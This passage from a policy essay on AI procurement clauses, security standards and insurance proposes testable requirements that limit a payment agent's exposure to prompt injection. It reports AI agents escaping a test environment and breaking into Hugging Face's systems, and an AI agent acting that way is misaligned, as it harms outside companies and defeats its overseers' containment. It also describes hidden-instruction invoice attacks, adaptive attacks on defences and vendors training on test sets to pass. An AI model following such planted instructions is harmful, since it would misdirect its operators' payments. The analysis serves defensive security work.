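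The June draft kept most of the data security duties. Contractors still had to restrict staff access to government data, separate it from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ended and preserve logs for 90 days after an incident. GSA dropped the ban on foreign components, which could have excluded products for containing a piece of open-source code. It also dropped two terms on the use of the model (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). One gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The other barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, so a vendor could have broken its contract by leaving a misuse filter on.

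The June draft was broader in one respect, since it covered every GSA contract that met its test, while the March version was meant for Schedule contracts. The June draft also added protection for vendors' trade secrets, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that vendors would not have to disclose source code or model weights.

Companies objected most to being responsible for suppliers they can't control. Pullin and colleagues note that an AI provider may have no contract with the government and may not know it is supporting a federal project. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a contractor may have nobody to sign the terms. PSC also asked GSA to phase the rule in, and the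 data company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it.

GSA accepted much of the criticism of flow-down. Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and the final clause largely follows that principle. A developer that publishes a model and never sees government data has no flow-down duties, but a company that hosts the same model for an agency does. The contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the contractor can rely on subcontractors' own statements and on existing audit reports or certificates. This keeps costs down, but any gaps in those documents carry over into the vetting. For example, a SOC 2 report may leave out the AI product.

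The final version also narrowed some security duties. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that metadata and logs no longer count as the model's "data outputs". The rules on storing and deleting government data may therefore not cover all the records an investigator would need after an attack. A vendor can now satisfy the clause with reports it already files under FedRAMP, if they contain the same information and the contracting officer gets them at the same time. This seems sensible, because a second report on the same incident adds little.

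Suppose a federal agency buys the payment agent through GSA. The vendor must provide an audit trail of the agent's steps and a commercially reasonable way for staff to intervene. It also has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards. In the earlier example, a cheaper model obeyed 6% of planted instructions instead of 2%. That increase arguably qualifies, but the vendor would know about it only if it had repeated the test. None of the duties MeriTalk lists requires such a test or stops an agent from releasing payments.

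The agency also has the right to run automated assessments of the model for safety and any other factor it chooses, and to suspend use at any time. It could therefore send the agent malicious invoices without asking the vendor's permission, a right that a private buyer would have to negotiate. But somebody at the agency has to write and run those tests. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clause but hoped that the agencies using it were prepared. Agencies had three weeks between the final text and the date the clause took effect.

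### The software attestation that OMB withdrew

The clause's future is uncertain because GSA can rescind a deviation more easily than a formal rule. The government quickly reversed an earlier software requirement. In May 2021, after Russian hackers reached federal agencies through a SolarWinds software update, President Biden ordered the government to buy software only from companies with secure development practices. OMB's memorandum M-22-18 put this order into effect in September 2022. Agencies had to obtain a form from each software producer stating that it followed certain NIST practices, such as protecting the systems it used to build software and checking for vulnerabilities before release.

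The company's chief executive or a delegate signed the form, which officials called an attestation, and no auditor had to check it. A false statement to the government could bring legal penalties, but the form gave agencies little information about whether the practices worked.

The government published the final form in March 2024 and began collecting it for critical software that June and for other software in September. In January 2025, President Biden ordered a new acquisition rule and stronger proof, including evidence that the government could check. President Trump cancelled those additions in June 2025. On 23 January 2026, OMB withdrew the original requirement in memorandum M-26-05, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form, but each now chooses its own requirements based on risk.

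The universal requirement therefore formally lasted three years and four months, but only about 19 months from the first collection deadline. How long a requirement lasts affects whether a vendor recovers the cost of building a control. If a secure build system costs $900,000 once and a requirement brings in $400,000 a year in extra margin, the vendor recovers its money after two years and three months. If the requirement lasts only 19 months, it brings in about $633,000 and the vendor loses $267,000, unless the system also prevents enough other losses to make up the difference. A vendor that expects a requirement to be short-lived has more reason to choose paper compliance.

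OMB reasonably criticized the form, since a signed statement is weak evidence. But the government withdrew the requirement without publishing a study of whether software had become safer, so nobody can tell how much security it gave up. The form was also easy to withdraw because the planned acquisition rule never took effect. FIPS 140 and CMMC, which are backed by law or formal regulation, have lasted longer.

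A clause in a signed contract gives a vendor somewhat more certainty than a memorandum, but the government can remove clauses too. In a July 2026 memo, the Department of Defense (2026) told contracting officers to remove certain requirements from existing contracts before the next extension or at the next scheduled administrative change. It also told them to use revised text on information security and supply chains in place of the published rules. If DoD adds the section 1513 requirements in the same way, it could add them quickly and remove them just as quickly. However, Congress would have to change the law to end DoD's duty to have such requirements.

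### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic wanted more controls on the use of its model, Claude, than DoD would accept, whereas in the earlier cases the buyer wanted more controls than the vendor offered. Anthropic sought assurances that DoD would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. DoD insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). After the talks failed, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and DoD designated the company a supply-chain risk.

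DoD held that the law and the chain of command should determine how the military uses a lawful tool. A commander who depends on a model can't easily stop during an operation to ask how the supplier interprets its terms. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This concern is plausible because vendors can often change a hosted model after the sale.

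Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance threatened basic rights. It also regarded the supply-chain designation as punishment for its public stance, not a response to a real security threat. DoD could have ended the contract and bought a different model. The designation goes further because other defence contractors may also have to stop using the company's products in their DoD work.

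Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations made under separate laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the September ruling as still standing in mid-November (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

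The dispute suggests that government buyers won't always create demand for controls that protect outsiders. Section 1513 may create demand for protecting model weights. But restrictions on a model's use can also protect third parties, and here DoD treated them as a reason to reject the vendor. Other developers deciding whether to keep similar limits now have to consider the government sales they could lose. DoD objected to limits on its own decisions, so the dispute provides little evidence of how it would treat a control against prompt injection, which protects the buyer.

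### European model clauses

The EU has ready-made contract terms for public bodies that buy AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current terms in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or policing, and a lighter version is for other AI. The full version covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and gives the buyer a right to audit. The buyer attaches the clauses to its contract and fills in annexes with the measures it expects.

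The main difference from the GSA clause is that the European terms are voluntary. A city can change them or leave them out, whereas GSA's contracting officers must include their clause in new solicitations it covers. The European terms cover in more detail how a vendor should manage an AI system's risks, while GSA's are more specific about government data and reporting deadlines. Neither set would by itself require the vendor to limit a payment agent to drafting payments.

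A city buying the payment agent would probably use the lighter set. The AI Act mostly classifies systems by the danger they pose to people's health, safety and rights, so an agent that pays invoices is unlikely to be high-risk, even if one hidden instruction could cost the city a large sum. The city would have to add the permission limit itself.

The EU may also introduce binding rules on who controls cloud services. Covington (2026) describes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act that would set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud providers selling to public bodies. Like GSA's preference for US-controlled models, these requirements would not prevent an agent from having excessive permissions, which can happen on a European cloud as easily as on an American one.

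## Whether firms add controls that no standard asks for

An omitted control is one that would reduce a known risk but that a standard neither names nor clearly implies. The strong form of the claim that enterprises have no reason to add such controls is that firms don't adopt them. The weak form is that fewer firms adopt them, and later, than if a standard had named them.

Suppose 70% of firms use a control two years after a standard first names it. If none of them used it before, the strong form fits. If 40% did, the weak form fits, and if 70% did, the listing changed nothing. Adoption often rises over time anyway, so a good study would also follow similar firms that the standard doesn't cover. Nobody seems to have done such a study for an AI control. Most of the evidence comes from audits, interviews and surveys in older parts of computer security, which can refute the strong form much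 more easily than they can measure the weak one.

### Gaps in organisations that comply perfectly

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong in an organisation that follows a security standard exactly and does nothing else. Six researchers divided up three US standards, one each for protecting federal tax data, payment card data and the electric grid, and read them line by line. They recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could lead to poor security, and dropped any concern they couldn't all agree on. Madhavan and colleagues later adapted this method for AI frameworks.

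Four compliance experts then judged some of the concerns. Two worked for New York City's cyber security agency, one represented a member of the payment card standards council, and one had helped write the electricity standards. An expert rated a concern "confirmed" if they had seen the problem or its effects, and "plausible" if they hadn't but thought it could occur elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Assessed by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
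| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRS Publication 1075 (tax data) | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electricity) | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Only some of the 148 concerns are omitted controls. The researchers attributed 76 to processes that lacked necessary detail, 45 to rules that could expose data, 24 to ambiguous wording and 3 to unenforceable rules. Some are clear omissions. For example, the tax standard had instructions for restoring backups after an attack, but none for checking whether the attacker had infected them too. The electricity standard required utilities to install security updates but not to test them first on equipment that wasn't supplying power.

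The confirmed concerns support the weak form, because the experts would have rejected most of the list if organisations reliably filled the gaps in their standards. But the same experts described organisations that had filled gaps. New York City has a board that reviews every requested change to its systems, and software that alerts its security staff when a new device joins the network, though the tax standard required neither. The city's experts rejected two concerns because the city already had suitable protections, such as encrypting whole tax records. The electricity expert had audited some facilities that went beyond the minimum and others that followed the standard exactly. The strong form can't explain why some organisations add controls and others don't.

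Four experts are too few to show how large the effect is. They confirmed 18 of 20 concerns about the card standard but only one of nine about the electricity standard. The electricity standard may be better, or its expert, who helped write it, may have been more lenient. That expert also found it hard to follow the survey's instructions to ignore protections in companion standards. The experts reviewed only a subset of the 148 concerns, which took them about 85 minutes each. Stevens and colleagues weighted that subset towards serious concerns, so the 73% confirmation rate doesn't apply to the full set. Most importantly, the audit didn't count how many compliant organisations had each gap, or compare them with organisations whose standard named the missing control.

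### Organisations that exceed their mandates

Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) tested the strong form more directly in a follow-up survey, *Above and Beyond*. They asked 40 US security professionals which measures their organisations used beyond those their standards required. Thirty-seven said their organisations went further than required. The 40 reported 300 extra measures, an average of 7.5 each. The most common was multi-factor login, with 32 mentions, followed by software that detects suspicious activity on computers (26) and regular reviews of who has access to what (21). Only nine mentioned workstations that reset to a clean state after each use.

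These counts aren't adoption rates, because someone whose standard already required multi-factor login had no reason to mention it. The sample probably overstates how many firms do more than they must. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and mailing lists and told people what the study was about, so security staff at firms that do only the minimum had less reason to answer. But even if the true share were a third instead of 37 in 40, the strong form would still be wrong about many firms.

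A defender of the strong form could reply that these measures were missing only from the participants' own standards. A hospital might have taken multi-factor login from a NIST catalogue that didn't bind it. This objection is reasonable, and the survey data can't rule it out. Phoning a supplier before changing its bank details is a better counterexample. None of the eight standards compared earlier explicitly includes this check, but it is a familiar precaution in accounts departments because a company that skips it can lose a lot of money.

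Extra measures can also be as ineffective as compliance that exists only on paper. Eleven participants described measures that did little or no good because their organisations managed them badly. One organisation paid six figures for intrusion detection systems and never took them out of storage.

### When doing more brings a penalty

Interviews from the electricity industry suggest why a firm might stop at the minimum. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 22 people who had implemented, audited, advised on or written the NERC CIP standards, which have bound US utilities for over 15 years. All 22 thought the standards gave the industry useful baseline security, though most saw little reward for exceeding them. An auditor can record a "positive observation" about a utility that exceeds the standards,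 but 12 participants said this was of little value without some tangible benefit.

The required controls take up a lot of staff time. One participant knew of a company that had spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, roughly a year of one person's work. Sixteen participants said that some utilities take people off operations and maintenance to prepare for audits. Fourteen described a zero-tolerance policy, under which a utility that handles 99.9% of its updates correctly is still in violation. A security manager in that position will sensibly spend the next free hour on the listed controls, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor spends every hour on speed.

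Utilities also do less than the standards require. Seventeen participants discussed the most frequently violated standards, which need constant attention and cover network boundaries, system security and configuration changes. Eighteen said that shortages of money or staff made the standards hard to implement. Including a control in a standard therefore doesn't guarantee its adoption, even when violations can bring large fines.

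Sometimes a rule discourages a better control. One participant complained that the electricity standard's password rules, which require a mix of character types, don't allow the longer, simpler passphrases that security experts now prefer. The electricity expert in the 2020 audit pointed out that a utility that takes extra precautions may discover a violation and be fined for it, even if it reports the violation itself. In a milder case, the card standard required assessors to make certain extra checks only if a firm had automated wireless monitoring, so a firm without it couldn't fail those checks.

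Sahin and colleagues didn't count how many utilities exceed the standards, so their study can't measure the weak form. It does suggest that leaving a control out of a standard can make firms less likely to adopt it. Under the earlier rule for when a control is worth adopting, a strict standard can raise the cost of controls it leaves out.

### Losses from incidents

An attack can lead a firm to add controls that no standard requires. In the 2022 survey, 21 of the 40 participants said that past incidents had led their organisations to add measures. This was the most common reason, even though the researchers hadn't asked about breaches. One healthcare manager said the anti-virus software their rules required had not prevented a breach, so the organisation added software that monitors for suspicious behaviour.

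Some participants also said that security teams find it easier to get a larger budget after a breach, and some of the new measures had nothing to do with the attack that prompted the spending. This is a real incentive to adopt controls that standards omit, but it works only after the damage is done, which is the delay that the weak form predicts.

AI agents have so far produced more warnings than known losses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stewarts, *When AI Goes Rogue*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed attacks by their agents on outside companies, but *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) notes that nobody had reported any damage from them. A finance director may find such incidents less persuasive than a $900,000 loss.

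A simulated attack can have some of the same effect as a real one. Three participants in the 2022 survey said they were more likely to add measures after a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The manufacturer could do something equivalent by sending its own payment agent an invoice with a line of white text and showing the result to the finance director.

### Insurers

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a firm's reason to add a control. Suppose the manufacturer has a 2% chance each year of losing $900,000 to payment fraud, and a second approval for every new bank account would prevent the loss for $10,000 a year.

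- Without insurance, the expected loss is 0.02 × $900,000 = $18,000 a year, so the second approval pays for itself.
- With a policy that covers everything above the first $50,000, the manufacturer's own expected loss is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. The approval now costs ten times what it saves the manufacturer.
- If the insurer excludes this kind of fraud, or covers it only when a second person approved the account, the approval is worth having again.

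A condition in an insurance policy is more useful to a firm than an exclusion because it specifies which control to add. For example, some crime insurance policies cover a fraudulent transfer only if staff first confirmed the new account details by phone.

Multi-factor login is the usual precedent for insurers driving the adoption of a security control, though they may have done more to make it universal than to start its use. Diana Kelley, security chief of the AI security vendor Noma Security, says in MSSP Alert's *AI risks a key driver behind cyber insurance growth evolution* that insurers used to take applicants' word for their controls and now want proof, including proof that multi-factor login is enforced. But multi-factor login was already the most common extra measure in the 2022 survey, and participants mainly attributed the measures they added to incidents, costs, and advice from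 experts or executives.

Insurers have so far been quicker to exclude AI risks than to set conditions for covering them. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a marketplace for contractors' insurance in the United States found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were in force. The records don't count individual policies, and one nationwide insurer could account for dozens of records. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, cautions that insurers don't necessarily apply the exclusions they file.

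These exclusions also matter less to the manufacturer than one might expect from the numbers. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the standard forms apply to general liability policies and remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury caused by generative AI. A theft from the manufacturer's own bank account is none of these, and any cover for it would normally be in a crime or cyber policy.

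The trend in cyber policies is less clear. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that insurers were adding AI exclusions to cyber and technology liability policies ahead of 2026 renewals. But Stewarts wrote in December 2026 that few insurers had adopted exclusions that would have affected a victim like Hugging Face, and it expected brokers and customers to resist them. Both accounts can be true, since an insurer can restrict cover for some AI losses and still pay for an ordinary break-in carried out by an AI agent. Several large insurers, including QBE and Beazley, were still reviewing their wording in August.

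Few insurers seem to make specific AI controls a condition of cover yet. The law firm Bowmans says that applicants for cyber insurance increasingly have to show evidence of AI governance, monitoring and human oversight. That could encourage a manufacturer to review what its payment agent does, but a written policy might be enough to satisfy the insurer. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends asking what prevents agents from reaching systems or data beyond their defined scope, which is a much better question. *Understanding LLMjacking* (2025), the insurer QBE's guide to attackers who hijack a company's access to a language model, recommends but does not require spending caps and defences against prompt injection. The insurer Chubb suggests that risk managers ask which controls their insurers expect and whether these will become binding, which implies that many are not binding now.

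Insurers can't simply reuse their existing lists of controls. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%) and would have helped only partly in the other 28. An insurer that asks only about multi-factor login and software updates will therefore miss most of what goes wrong with AI. But the incidents include biased decisions and other harmful outputs that security controls were never meant to prevent, so the 92% doesn't show how often a limit on an agent's permissions would have worked. In *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?*, PYMNTS expects cover and premiums to depend increasingly on permission controls, approval thresholds and monitoring, which would in effect make these a new standard set by insurers.

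### Laws, large customers and default settings

A law can require a result without naming the control that achieves it. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model but not prompt injection, although the general wording would cover it. A vendor of a high-risk system will therefore need some defence against prompt injection even if no standard lists one. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

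These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A vendor of hiring software therefore has a reason to prepare but no legal duty yet. A vendor of a payment agent may never have these duties, because the agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. A vendor that follows the EU's official standards for the Act will be presumed to comply with the parts of the law that they cover, so vendors could leave out controls that the standards omit.

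Under negligence law, a firm can be liable for omitting a control that no standard requires. In a 1932 case, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies provided radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could take the same view of a company that let an AI agent release payments without any limit. This gives firms some reason to add cheap, obvious controls, but the reason is weaker for a vendor whose contract caps its liability to customers.

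A large customer whose business is valuable enough can also make it worthwhile for a vendor to build a control that standards omit. The best-documented attempt is the JPMorgan Chase letter, which helped produce a shared list of security settings, but no published evidence shows that it changed any products.

Default settings get around the problem by making adoption the easiest option, as Microsoft eventually did with the TPM chip. The 2022 survey suggests why this works. Participants rated measures that mostly run by themselves, such as multi-factor login, at 4.35 out of 5 on average. For every other type of measure, the odds of a higher rating were 81% to 89% lower. If the platform the vendor uses to build its payment agent required human approval before every payment by default, the vendor would ship that control without deciding to add it. But the vendor could also turn the approval off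 to speed up a sales demonstration.

### What surveys show about AI controls

The data on AI-specific controls are weak. Insurance Post's *QBE sounds alarm over supplier AI cyber exposures* reports a survey for QBE of 400 decision-makers at UK companies with 100 to 2,000 employees, which found that only 28% of the companies audit their suppliers' AI systems. QBE sells insurance against this risk, and "audit" could mean anything from reading a questionnaire to testing an agent. Still, the figure suggests that most companies don't check their suppliers for AI controls at all, whether or not a standard includes them.

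In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, 97% of the organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application said they lacked proper access controls for AI. But this group was 13% of the 600 organisations studied, or about 80, and all 600 had suffered a breach of some kind. Organisations with good controls are less likely to end up in such a sample. The PYMNTS Intelligence survey of finance executives asked whether approval controls keep up with payments, but not whether anyone had limited what an AI agent may do.

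None of these surveys gives a usable rate for agent permissions, injection testing or monitoring, so they can't show whether firms adopt controls that standards name more often than controls they omit. It would be fairly easy to compare logging with separate agent identities. Most of the eight standards name logging or monitoring for AI, but none names a separate identity for each agent. If the weak form is right, more firms will log their agents' actions than give each agent its own account. A single survey that found this wouldn't prove much, because logging is useful for other reasons and may be easier. The evidence would be much stronger if the gap narrowed after a standard such as NIST's planned agent overlay named separate identities.

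Evidence from older areas is mixed. Most Cyber Essentials holders said that listing a control in the standard made little difference to them, while nursing homes got worse on unscored measures. Limits on AI agents are newer than firewalls and less familiar to managers, so naming them in a standard may matter more. This is a guess until somebody collects the data.

### The reply that risk-based standards omit nothing

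Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 oblige a firm to assess and treat its risks, so their defenders can argue that the question is mistaken because any control that a serious risk calls for is already required. Some rules that look like checklists work this way too. FAIR Institute's *How Much of Your Security Program Is Mandatory?* explains that the payment card standard lets a firm meet a requirement with controls of its own choosing if it provides a targeted risk analysis, executive approval and other evidence. US health privacy rules call some safeguards "addressable", meaning that a firm can leave one out only if it justifies the decision.

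The reply is correct in principle and describes how a well-run security team works, but the firm has to find the risk and rate it honestly, and many firms struggle with this. Fourteen of the 22 people in the electricity study said that rules that state only a goal could be difficult for utilities. One described utilities that had trouble writing a supply chain risk plan because the standard didn't say what to put in it. Seven said that small utilities lack the staff to work out their own solutions and need step-by-step instructions. Sahin and colleagues suggest combining flexible goals with an optional set of detailed steps. This would suit a small manufacturer buying its first AI agent equally well.

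The British survey is a more direct test. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to treat its risks, yet many organisations certified to it but not to Cyber Essentials met only some of the five basic Cyber Essentials controls. The sample was small, and some organisations may have had good reasons for the gaps. But such gaps should have been much rarer if the general duty worked as argued in the reply.

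Another problem with the reply is what it counts as a requirement. Thirty-three of the 40 participants in the 2022 survey used NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, under which logins should be as strong as the risk warrants. Stevens and colleagues couldn't tell whether that makes multi-factor login a requirement or an extra. If a specialist reading the text can't tell, a vendor can easily decide that multi-factor login isn't required. A duty to treat risk gives firms a reason to add unlisted controls, but a much weaker one than a specific rule such as "the agent must not be able to release payments".

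### Deployers and vendors

Many organisations that deploy AI add controls that their standards don't require, and they have good reason to, because they suffer most of the loss when something goes wrong. Adoption would probably still be faster or wider if a standard named the control, though the evidence doesn't show by how much. The 2020 audit found real gaps in compliant organisations, the electricity study explains why some firms stop at the minimum, and the most common reason for going further is an incident that has already happened. Small deployers are likely to be the slowest, since they have the fewest staff to look for risks that nobody has listed.

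The evidence on vendors is thinner because these studies mostly asked organisations how they protect their own systems, not what they build into the products they sell. The strong form is probably false for vendors too. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it, and some AI developers protect their model weights although ordinary customers have little reason to demand it. But the weak form should apply more strongly to vendors, since contracts that cap their liability leave most of the loss with their customers. For controls that protect neither the vendor nor the buyer, such as many misuse filters, the strong form may be close to the truth unless a law or an unusually concerned customer requires them.

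## How to write a requirement that produces a working control

A buyer might first write, "The vendor shall protect the agent against prompt injection." The vendor of a payment agent could comply by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore orders in invoices. The buyer would have trouble showing that this was inadequate, because the requirement doesn't define protection or failure.

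### Technology, test result or risk process

The manufacturer could instead name a technology: "The vendor shall scan every invoice with an injection filter." A reviewer can check this from a system diagram, but the vendor could set the filter to record suspicious invoices without stopping them. Attackers also learn to get past filters. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that adjust to each defence, using a small open model. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive one 41.8%. A requirement that names today's best filter may be out of date within months.

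Naming a technology in a requirement works much better when the mechanism itself rules out the harm. "The accounting system shall deny the agent's account the right to release payments" is just as easy to check and stays valid whichever model the vendor uses. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. An AI attacker that learned from its failures tried to extract secrets from nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a check in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The experiment didn't involve payments, but ordinary code can also easily refuse a payment command.

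A requirement can specify a test result and leave the method to the vendor, such as "The agent shall obey no more than 5% of planted instructions." The test measures what the manufacturer cares about, and anyone with the test invoices can repeat it, but the vendor can game it by training the agent on those invoices. The 5% limit could stay the same for years, but the invoices become outdated quickly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

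The manufacturer could also demand a process: "The vendor shall assess prompt injection risks every quarter and treat any that it rates high." The manufacturer can easily check for dated assessments, but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor can avoid treating a risk by rating it medium. This wording stays current the longest because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

For the payment agent, the accounting system should block the release of payments, a test should measure how often the model follows attackers' instructions, and a quarterly review should look for attacks that the test misses.

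### A testable requirement for the payment agent

All the numbers in this requirement are invented.

| Subject | Requirement | How the manufacturer checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | The agent can release $0 without approval from a named employee and cannot edit bank details. The accounting system enforces both limits | It tells the agent to release one dollar and to change a test supplier's account |
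| Attack set | 300 malicious invoices: 200 from a published set, and 100 that an outside tester writes for this agent and keeps secret | It reads the tester's report |
| Maximum success rate | The agent obeys at most 5% of the invoices in each group, with ten tries per invoice | It gets separate results for each group and each attacker goal |
| Useful work | The agent correctly drafts payments for 95% of 1,000 honest invoices, with the same settings | The tester mixes honest and malicious invoices |
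| Alerts | Staff hear of a blocked action within 10 minutes, with at most one false alert per 1,000 honest invoices | The tester triggers blocked actions and times the alerts |
| Logs | The vendor keeps records of documents read, tool calls, approvals and model versions for 12 months, where the agent cannot alter them | It reconstructs one test attack from the logs |
| Retest | The agent passes again before a new model, filter or set of instructions handles real invoices | It compares the model version in the logs with the one in the report |

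**The payment limit** is zero because the manufacturer wants an agent that only drafts payments. A buyer that allows small automatic payments needs a daily total as well as a limit on each payment. With only a $500 limit per payment, a hijacked agent could send 200 payments of $499, a total of $99,800. The requirement specifies a named employee because the agent might otherwise supply both approvals. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

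In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* (2026), Donald Kossmann suggests further limits for agents that spend money, including approved suppliers, expiry dates on permissions and a way for staff to revoke an agent's authority immediately. Kossmann is the technology chief of a company that handles payment disputes, so he has an interest in detailed records, but these limits would help any buyer.

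**The success rate** means little without the number of tries. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked an agent with five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the attacker could try each task 25 times. In the earlier example, the payment agent obeyed 2% of planted instructions in March. If each try were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have an 18% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so that agent would fail the new test badly.

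Real tries aren't independent, because some attacks fail every time. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one try and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 independent tries, the rate would have been 3.0%. The tester therefore has to run all ten tries, because the manufacturer can't calculate the ten-try result from the success rate on one try.

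The same comparison shows that a limit can favour one supplier. Four of Anthropic's models had rates between 2.0% and 5.9% within 15 tries, while the best model from any other company had 16.5%. If the manufacturer's test gave similar results, a 5% limit would effectively require an Anthropic model unless the vendor added other defences. That may be justified, but the manufacturer should know it before choosing the limit. A limit of zero would be unrealistic for any supplier. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

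The number of invoices also matters. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 8%, well above the limit. In a test with 40 invoices and up to two failures allowed, it would pass 37% of the time. With 300 invoices and up to 15 failures allowed, it would pass only 3% of the time.

**The attack set** includes secret invoices because testing only with known attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against an agent running an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then developed new attacks against that model on one group of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best one worked 81% of the time. The model dates from 2024 and newer ones resist attacks far better, but the method still suits a procurement test.

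A tester can save work by writing attacks against a robust model first. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, retested successful attacks on other models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Gray Swan published only a small part of the collection and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes, so a buyer's tester will still have to write most attacks.

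**Separate results for each goal** prevent a good average from hiding a serious weakness. Tricking the agent into sending a harmless email is much less serious than getting it to forward a year of supplier contracts. CAISI found that success rates varied widely across its five tasks, and some of the most damaging attacks succeeded less often than the average. Before paying for a test, the manufacturer should list the outcomes it fears most. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to a bank choosing whether to test its locks or its employees. A team equipped for the wrong test can leave the bank with a false sense of security.

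Logs have to be kept long enough to investigate invoice fraud, which may come to light only when the real supplier asks for payment, perhaps two months later. Retests also need a deadline, such as ten working days. Without one, the vendor could face delays like those of FIPS 140 developers, who sometimes waited more than a year for approval of a corrected version. An urgent security fix should go live before it is retested.

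### How a vendor could pass and still be unsafe

Suppose the vendor trains the agent on the published invoices. The agent then obeys the attacks in 2 of the 200 published invoices and 13 of the 100 secret ones. Its overall rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%, but it obeys 13% of the attacks it hasn't seen. The requirement therefore applies the limit to each group separately. The tester must also write new secret invoices for every retest, because the vendor can train on any it has already seen.

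The vendor could also submit an unusually safe configuration. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. The payment agent's tester should therefore use the manufacturer's settings and tools. The requirement for useful work prevents the vendor from passing the test with an agent that never obeys an attacker only because it treats every invoice as suspicious.

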